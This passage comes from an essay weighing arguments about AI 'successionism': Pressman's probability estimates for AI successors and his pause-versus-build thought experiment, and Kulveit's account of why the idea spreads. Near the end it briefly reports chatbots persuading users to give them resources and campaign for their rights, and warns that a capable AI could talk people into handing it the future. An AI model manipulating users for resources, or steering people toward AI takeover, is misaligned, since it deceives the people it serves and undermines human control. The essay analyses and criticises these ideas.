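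It is also the wrong outcome to measure. One reader pointed out that a paperclip maximizer could be self-aware, spread across many cooperating systems, free of loops and always learning, and still make paperclips. If value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, so that losing one part loses nearly all of it, Pressman's figures imply a 54% chance of failure rather than one in 2.5 million. If each property instead contributed a sixth of the value, the average future would be worth 88% of a perfect one. The same six guesses can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on how the parts of value combine.

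They also describe successors only at the time they take over. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would later get rid of it. If each of the six properties had a 90% chance of lasting, the product would fall from 0.46 to 0.25.

Pressman uses his estimate to argue against a long pause in AI development. He imagines a choice between two buttons. The first starts a 30-year pause, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The second builds AI, with a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and fills the universe with lives worth 70% as much as ours would have been. He would press the second, unless the successor was a paperclip maximizer.

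But building AI comes out ahead even if the successor is worthless. If a future without either disaster is worth 1, the pause is worth 0.85 on average and building AI is worth 0.97, or 0.9 with a worthless successor. About 14% of people alive today would also be expected to die under the pause, against 10% if AI is built. The conclusion depends almost entirely on his guesses that nuclear war is more likely than an AI takeover and that a pause would do nothing to prevent the war. If the 15% and the 10% were swapped, the pause would be worth 0.9 and building AI 0.955, so the successor's worth would then decide which was better.

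### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people find successionist claims attractive, setting aside whether the claims are true. Many people who build AI have heard the argument that it could be catastrophic, and they think of themselves as good people. They expect machines to overtake them at things they are proud of, and they grew up believing that technology makes life better. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together. An idea that makes the builders heroes on the right side of history, with a good future ahead, relieves the discomfort, so it has an advantage over ideas that don't.

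He thinks such ideologies combine older beliefs that humans are cruel, that we should extend moral concern to more beings, that parents should let their children go their own way, and that history moves in one direction. AI systems may also spread the idea. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can get protection and resources from their users, though developers usually train their products to seem harmless instead.

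An explanation of why people like an idea isn't evidence that the idea is false. One reader replied that Kulveit could have written much the same post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering his arguments. Kulveit answered that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of doom. Pressman explains the pessimists in a similar way, saying he thinks many came to fear the paperclip maximizer by reading thousands of pages of Yudkowsky's persuasive writing, including a novel. Both accounts may be partly right, so the number of intelligent people on either side is weak evidence about who is correct.

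Some people accept succession without finding it comforting. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI lab said rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everyone dying. Like Sutton, he sees succession as inevitable, but he does not share Sutton's pride in it.

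Kulveit does argue against successionism in an appendix. He thinks its defenders often claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, and then treat this as support for the kind we are likely to get. He also argues that humans are far from being as wise as they could be, individually or together, so if a handover is ever right, wiser descendants should decide on it. In his view, we don't understand consciousness or value well enough to know what we would be destroying, and since most people want their children to inherit the future, a succession would probably take force or trickery.

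His warning about persuasion applies to Faggella's test. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, though they had made no obvious progress in moral philosophy. A far more capable AI could make people glad to hand it the future, whether or not it was worthy.
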